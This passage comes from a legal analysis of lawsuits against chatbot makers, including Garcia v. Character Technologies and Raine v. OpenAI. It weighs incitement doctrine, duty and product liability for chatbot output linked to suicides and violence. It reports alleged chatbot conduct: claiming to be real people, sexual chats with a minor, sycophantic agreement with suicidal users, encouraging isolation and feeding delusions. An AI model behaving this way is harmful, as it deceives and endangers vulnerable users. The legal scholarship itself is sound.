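The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not mention any of the four appeals in its order, or discuss *Brandenburg* or incitement. Judge Conway did cite other media cases that plaintiffs had lost. She cited *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a Florida suit that blamed television for a boy's violence, and *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a suit over a rap recording, to support the audience's right to receive programs and music. She cited cases about a video game and Dungeons & Dragons as examples of protected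 media, and again for the point that ideas are not products. Because she had not found that the chatbot's output was speech, she did not have to decide what a plaintiff must prove to recover damages for speech.

### Which claims went forward

The negligence claim raised the issue of duty, on which KHJ had lost in *Weirum*. Character Technologies argued, as KHJ had, that it had no special relationship with the person who died. Conway found no support for Garcia's argument that it did. Florida courts recognize a duty to prevent suicide when a defendant has taken custody of someone, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son.

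But Florida law also imposes a duty whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others, under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). A later Florida decision adds that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app, and Conway held that this was enough. Mosk had reasoned similarly about KHJ's broadcasts in *Weirum*, but Conway did not cite that case.

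The judge also did not require the very high degree of foreseeability that the *McCollum* court had demanded to protect artistic expression. The company could have asked for that threshold if she had treated the chatbot's output as speech, so postponing the constitutional question made the ordinary negligence claim easier to plead.

On product liability, Conway separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product in a case where the plaintiff claimed its design had distracted a driver. Garcia objected both to content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave Characters human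 mannerisms. Conway held that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore allowed the product claims to proceed only where they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app."

This line is clear for the missing age check, because a check would happen before a child read any messages. It is much less clear for the characters' mannerisms. The complaint mentions an ellipsis that imitates typing, which is part of the interface, but also stuttering and sounds like "Uhm," which are part of the text. A defendant could argue that objecting to how a character talks means objecting to expression.

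Conway also allowed claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and one under a Florida statute against simulating sexual acts online for children under 16. Garcia had adequately pleaded deception, for example by alleging that many Characters insisted they were real people. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the model and knew from its own research that such systems were dangerous. Conway dropped Alphabet at Garcia's request.

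She rejected only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts set a high standard for outrageous conduct and typically require offensive physical contact. The alleged conduct was also directed at Setzer, not at his mother, who was not present and did not know about it.

### Criticism and defense of the order

Most of the criticism concerns the few paragraphs on speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, makes probably the best objection. Barrett was asking whether a company makes an editorial choice when software removes or promotes other people's posts, which matters if the company claims rights as a speaker. But Conway had already ruled that *Garcia* was about users' rights to receive messages, and those messages were new text rather than other people's posts. AEI argued that *Brown* should have decided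 the matter, since a chatbot communicates ideas through characters and dialogue, and interactive stories have existed since the choose-your-own-adventure books of 1969.

FIRE (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech nonprofit, added that human intentions are present anyway. Developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it produces the kind of output they want, and users steer it with their messages. FIRE also quoted Garcia's complaint, which blamed the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell through their C.AI product." Her position is awkward because she attributes the words to the company when arguing about fault but to nobody when arguing about the First Amendment. FIRE pointed out that Barrett wrote only for herself, on facts not before the court, and said only that the constitutional implications "might" differ.

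Law professor Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, doubted that pleasing the audience makes output any less expressive. A superhero film is still speech even if the studio chose every detail to sell tickets. Bambauer also noted that Conway called the content of the chats "expressions" in the product liability section of the order. She approved of that section because it limited the product claims to features such as age checks and so avoided the usual First Amendment defense.

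FIRE's brief also quoted one of the four appeals, *Olivia N.*, on the "obvious" chilling effect of imposing a duty of care on broadcasters, and cited *Zamora* and *Davidson* for the same point. FIRE argued that if developers were liable for harmful reactions to words, they would limit their systems' output to what suited the most sensitive members of society. It also warned that if AI output were not speech, a government could forbid chatbots from criticizing officials, and nobody could sue over a defamatory answer, because only speech can defame.

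Those last consequences would follow from a ruling that AI output is never speech, and Conway did not make that ruling. The best defense of her order is that she lacked the facts to go further. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief supporting Garcia that First Amendment questions like these require factual inquiry that a court cannot complete on a motion to dismiss. Even FIRE's argument depends on how closely developers control what a model writes. The order also describes the influence of users' settings on the Characters as uncertain. The company could have produced evidence on both points later and raised its defense again.

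TLPC's other arguments are weaker. It argued that model output comes from statistical methods and lacks human purpose, and that copyright law already denies protection to works without a human author. But copyright gives authors rights in what they made, and the company was relying on the rights of an audience.

The need for facts is only a partial answer to AEI's objection, because evidence about the developers' intentions would matter less if the case is about readers. Waiting also prolongs the chilling effect of litigation, which the *McCollum* court said quick dismissals reduce. Postponing the decision is easier to defend than using Barrett's concurrence to justify the delay.

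### The request for an early appeal and the settlement

A defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the judge can allow an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable legal question if an answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked Conway to allow such an appeal and to pause the proceedings while the higher court considered the question.

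FIRE supported the request, arguing that early rulings on a new technology can fix the law for decades. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which broadly interpreted the statute protecting internet companies from liability for users' posts. Hundreds of courts later followed that interpretation. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also supported an immediate appeal. In a post about the brief, EFF wrote that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of both creators and users, and that it involves users' right to receive information.

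The suit was still pending in Conway's court in September 2025, when Garcia testified to the Senate. She had filed a second amended complaint in July, and the parties were gathering evidence and disputing whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. The case has since reportedly settled, along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, according to midwesterncitizen's Substack newsletter, *When Chatbots Talk*.

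A settlement would prevent an appeals court from reviewing the order in this case, but it would not by itself vacate the order. Lawyers can still cite it, though like *Waller* it is only persuasive authority. On the First Amendment, it gives plaintiffs little more than an example of a judge who wanted to know more before deciding. Conway's rulings on users' rights, duty and products are more useful to later litigants because she decided those points, although she did so on unproven allegations. Her rulings on duty and products also interpret Florida law, on which the Florida Supreme Court is the final authority.

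## If chatbot output is speech, do the media cases still protect it?

Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's words are speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says that if a later court decides they are, most tort claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement. That follows only if the rule of *Olivia N.*, *Herceg* and *McCollum*, which involved works made for the public, also applies to private exchanges. A chatbot writes for one person, who may already have told it about suicidal thoughts, and suits over these exchanges often challenge the software as well as the words.

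### One listener or a mass audience

Plaintiffs can start from *McCollum* itself, where Justice Croskey distinguished *Weirum* partly because nobody had interacted with Osbourne's listeners. A chatbot composes each reply after receiving the user's last message. In that respect it is less like a record than KHJ's broadcasts were, since the announcers addressed everyone who was tuned in and could not hear them.

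In 1992, Sims proposed that courts presume the First Amendment protects media speech, because the media's function is to spread ideas and information to the public. Courts would then weigh other facts against that presumption, including whether anyone could have identified the potential victim beforehand, whether the speaker knew of the danger, and whether the defendant originated the speech or merely passed it on. All of these would weigh against a company whose chatbot answers a user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. The presumption would also be weaker, since only one person receives the reply. When Sims wrote, however, courts had not adopted this test.

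Defendants can reasonably answer that *Weirum* depended on what KHJ asked its listeners to do. Interaction makes urging possible, but a chatbot can interact with users without urging them to do anything. In the Netflix brief reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh compared personalized recommendations to a bookseller who suggests a novel to a regular customer based on past purchases. The novel does not lose its protection because the bookseller knew the customer's tastes. Volokh also said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that emotional manipulation does not set chatbots apart, because most great literature aims at it. The bookseller comparison is less convincing for a chatbot, which writes something new for the customer instead of recommending a work that other people also read.

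Plaintiffs can add that a duty to answer suicidal users carefully would have a smaller chilling effect than liability in *Olivia N.*, because a chatbot company can treat those users differently, while NBC had to choose one version of a film for its whole audience. The duty would still affect some other users' conversations, since software can only estimate who is at risk, and a company afraid of lawsuits would probably set it to interrupt novelists and grieving relatives too.

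### The criminal cases on encouraging suicide

Two states' highest courts have decided cases about people who pressed someone toward suicide in private messages. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. At 17, she had repeatedly urged her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to go through with his planned suicide. The trial judge found that he stopped partway, and that she told him by telephone to continue and then did nothing to get help. The crime requires wanton or reckless conduct, so prosecutors did not have to prove that she intended his death. The court rejected her First Amendment defense because the state was punishing her for causing a death, even though she had used only words.

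By contrast, *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) mostly favored First Amendment protection. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, looked for suicidal people online, posed as a suicidal young woman and made suicide pacts with them that he did not mean to keep. Two of them died. Minnesota made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide, and the state's Supreme Court held that the bans on advising and encouraging violated the First Amendment. It kept the ban on assisting, which can cover speech that gives a person what they need to carry out the act. The court also found that the incitement exception did not apply, because it covers only speech urging lawless action and suicide is not illegal in Minnesota.

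A chatbot company would cite *Melchert-Dinkel* to show that private, targeted encouragement can be protected speech, even from someone acting in bad faith. But the Minnesota court struck down a general criminal ban that also threatened people who merely discuss a right to die. It did not decide whether a family could recover damages for a death. *Carter* helps plaintiffs more, because it allowed punishment for words that led to a suicide without the specific intent that *McCollum* required. But its facts were extreme, since Carter knew that an attempt was under way and told Roy to resume it. The case would help a plaintiff with similar facts much more than one whose relative received weeks of vague sympathy. Neither decision binds a court in California or Florida.

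### Whose intent counts

Carter and Melchert-Dinkel knew what they were writing, but a chatbot's messages have no such human author. Wellstood (2000) argued in *Tort Liability of the Media* that courts should keep the *Brandenburg* test as a bright line in media cases. If a court applied that test to a chatbot, it would have to find the required intent in either the system or its maker.

Attributing intent to the system would be a large step, since the law normally looks for the intent of a person or a company. Looking for the maker's intent is more conventional, but the evidence is unlikely to help plaintiffs. The complaint in *Doe v. OpenAI*, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model "to never say no" and to stay engaged however dangerous a conversation became. If true, that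 shows OpenAI intended to keep people talking, but not that it intended anyone to die. The parents in *McCollum* made a stronger allegation, that the defendants knew the music would produce an uncontrollable impulse to self-destruction in people like their son, and the court still found no intent.

The same problem affects claims based on section 401 of California's Penal Code, the law against encouraging suicide that the McCollums also cited. Four of the early suits against OpenAI base a negligence claim on it, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. They argue that breaking a criminal law is itself evidence of carelessness. A chatbot that discusses a user's plans comes much closer than a record company to the direct participation that *McCollum* required, but intent is still just as hard to prove.

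If neither the system nor its maker can have the necessary intent, the incitement test would protect everything a chatbot writes, including a direct instruction to a suicidal child to act at once. Plaintiffs can argue that this makes it the wrong test. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages to one woman, the U.S. Supreme Court required only recklessness, explaining that incitement needs a stricter rule because it is so close to political protest. That reason hardly applies to a private reply to someone in distress. Judge Rubin had similar doubts in *Herceg* about applying a rule made for crowds to a lone reader. Of the test's elements, intent therefore transfers least well from the media cases, although a lower court might hesitate to replace it without guidance from the U.S. Supreme Court.

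### What the company knew about the user

Osbourne and CBS had never heard of John McCollum, but *Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of liability when a company has a user's own account of their distress. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. They say the company still never cut off a conversation.

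OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Raine had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported that OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of the product.

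These facts help each side on a different element of negligence. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, like the warnings in Hustler's article. They also make it hard to argue that suicide was unforeseeable, because a system would not keep recommending help unless it had detected signs of danger. The earlier suicidal thoughts weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused the death, but they also make the risk more apparent. A warning in a chat differs from one printed in a magazine because later replies can undo it. Jurors would have to read the whole conversation to judge whether the referrals outweighed ChatGPT's other replies.

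OpenAI could argue that no employee read the flagged messages, but foreseeability does not require actual knowledge, and a court could reasonably expect a company that built a risk detector to use its results. A better defense is that a flag indicates increased risk but does not predict a death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and most of them will not die by suicide. A court that kept *McCollum*'s high threshold of foreseeability could still reject a claim like the Raines', though it could no longer say that the victim was unknown.

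Knowledge alone also does not create a duty to act. If the Raines complain that OpenAI should have ended the chats or alerted Raine's parents, the company can call that nonfeasance and deny any special relationship. They therefore have reason to stress that the chatbot kept producing replies that deepened the danger, which is a complaint of misfeasance, as in *Weirum*. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a similar theory in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the family of a 23-year-old alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself from other people.

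Suits over violence against others also raise the knowledge question. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a widow's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband died. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow says that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported her reply in October. Like the motorist in *Weirum*, her husband had no part in the communication that allegedly led to his death, so her claim depends heavily on what the gunman revealed in his chats.

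Even if a court found a duty, the plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. AEI points out that many factors influence a suicide, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend largely on causation.

### Design or content

Product liability lets plaintiffs avoid arguing about words if they can separate the product from its content. Two appellate decisions make that harder. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which Sims recounts, two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that product liability concerns tangible items, whereas a how-to book is "pure thought and expression." It declined to treat the book like an aeronautical chart, which other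 courts had classed as a product. It also refused to require publishers to check the accuracy of their books.

*James v. Meow Media* (6th Cir. 2002) arose from a school shooting in Kentucky by a 14-year-old. The victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that he had used. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims, holding among other things that the ideas and images in such works are not products. It also objected to regulating speech through jury verdicts. In a passage that Volokh's brief quotes, the court wrote that judges need "a clear limitation" in a statute or regulation to evaluate, which a damages award does not contain.

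Both cases help a chatbot company when the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote, but *Winter* helps less against an ordinary negligence claim. Putnam had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and sold them without editing, so it was distributing other people's work. Nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies, so a chatbot company would have trouble identifying a separate author whose work it was merely distributing.

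Google relied on the distinction between products and expression in *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit over the suicide of a 36-year-old man who had used its Gemini chatbot. In May 2026, it argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered that the outputs are not speech and that the First Amendment gives no right to sell a dangerously designed product just because it imitates human language (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). If the outputs are speech, the plaintiffs are left with only the argument about dangerous design.

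The suits over social media addiction suggest how a court might handle this question. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, which examined the alleged defects one at a time instead of ruling on whole platforms. She let claims over weak age checks and parental controls proceed, but held that the First Amendment barred a claim over the timing and clustering of notifications about the companies' own content. A month earlier, a Los Angeles judge had held that the platforms were not products but had let a negligence claim proceed. According to Dechert, a federal magistrate judge dismissed product claims in *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025) partly because product liability does not cover how a company moderates content.

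A defect-by-defect approach would distinguish among the features in the chatbot suits. One useful test is whether the alleged defect would exist whatever the chatbot wrote. A missing age check clearly would, and so would a missing limit on session length. Memory is harder to classify because storing a user's past messages is a technical function, but the alleged harm usually comes from what the chatbot then says with them. A tendency to agree with everything, as alleged in *Doe*, is almost entirely a matter of content. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes a death to OpenAI's "deliberate design decisions," but a chatbot's replies are still content even if they are described as design decisions.

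Missing crisis safeguards are the most contested feature, because a safeguard has to react to what people say. Volokh argues in his brief that courts cannot require warnings on protected works, since a compelled warning changes the message. That argument has some force against a rule dictating the chatbot's words, but less against a rule requiring the company to end a session or alert a parent. California's companion chatbot law, in effect since 2026, requires operators to keep a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The law partly answers the objection in *Meow Media*, because judges can evaluate a legislature's rule instead of a jury's, but it could still fail First Amendment review. A 13-year-old girl's suit against Google, filed on November 4, 2026 and described in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), includes a claim under that law and alleges that Gemini sent no alert to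 her parents or school.

### Rulings in 2026

Many of the suits against OpenAI are now in one San Francisco court. On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 13 of them, including *Raine*, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also stayed further challenges to the complaints, which postponed any argument there about *Olivia N.* and *McCollum*, both of which bind that court. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

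Other courts have let claims continue on narrower grounds. On April 13, federal judge Richard Seeborg in Northern California refused to dismiss or pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI had objected that the family was also suing in state court over the mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Because the ruling dealt with overlapping suits, it gives little guidance about speech.

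In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*, a defamation suit over chatbot output. The plaintiff claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the judge identified that claim as a new issue but did not resolve it. If a court accepts a chatbot's output as evidence of how it was built, that could affect how plaintiffs prove a maker's intent. But defamation has its own First Amendment rules, so the case does not weaken the incitement requirement in physical-injury cases.

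In the social media litigation, a federal judge in Oakland refused on February 9 to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). Nine days later, a state judge in San Jose tentatively rejected TikTok's attempt to end California's suit over addictive features. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported that TikTok had relied on Section 230, the law on users' posts that was at issue in *Zeran*. That defense applies poorly to a chatbot company, because the company's own model wrote the text.

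### Three replies to the same user

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the company's system records the message. The chatbot replies with (a) a sad story in which a character dies by suicide, (b) sympathetic agreement that suicide would be understandable, or (c) a direct plea to act that night. The user dies soon afterwards, and the family can prove that the reply contributed. The table assumes that the reply is speech.

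| Reply | *Weirum* | *Olivia N.* | *Herceg* | *McCollum* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sad story | Liability only on a broad reading | Protected | Protected: no advocacy | Protected; duty doubtful |
| (b) Sympathetic agreement | A jury could find liability | Protected: no urging | Protected: advocacy at most | Protected as an opinion; duty arguable |
| (c) Direct urging | Liability likely | Protection uncertain: urging, but whose intent? | Uncertain: intent, and whether suicide is a lawless act | Duty likely; intent disputed |

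The story is the easiest case for the company. The user's disclosure makes harm more foreseeable, but a court would be reluctant to weigh that risk against the value of a story. The family would do better to argue that the chatbot should have offered help along with the story.

Liability for the sympathetic reply depends on whether the court applies the incitement test or ordinary negligence. *McCollum* protected a similar view of suicide in Osbourne's lyrics, and the incitement test is the same even when the audience is one person. Under ordinary negligence, expressing that view to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts looks careless, and a jury could find it negligent.

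When a chatbot directly urges a user to act, most of the elements that the later courts found missing are present. The urging is live, calls for an immediate act, and reaches a person likely to respond. The family would cite Croskey's remark in *McCollum* about "reckless importuning," and the company would cite the specific intent that the rest of the opinion requires.

Actual conversations are harder to classify. According to the Raines' complaint, as reported by the Daily Journal, ChatGPT told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival. That goes beyond sympathy but is not a request. In *Garcia*, the persona asked Setzer to come home, but the quoted words did not mention death. A judge who read only the final message could call it harmless role-play, while one who also read Setzer's earlier disclosures might see it as urging suicide.
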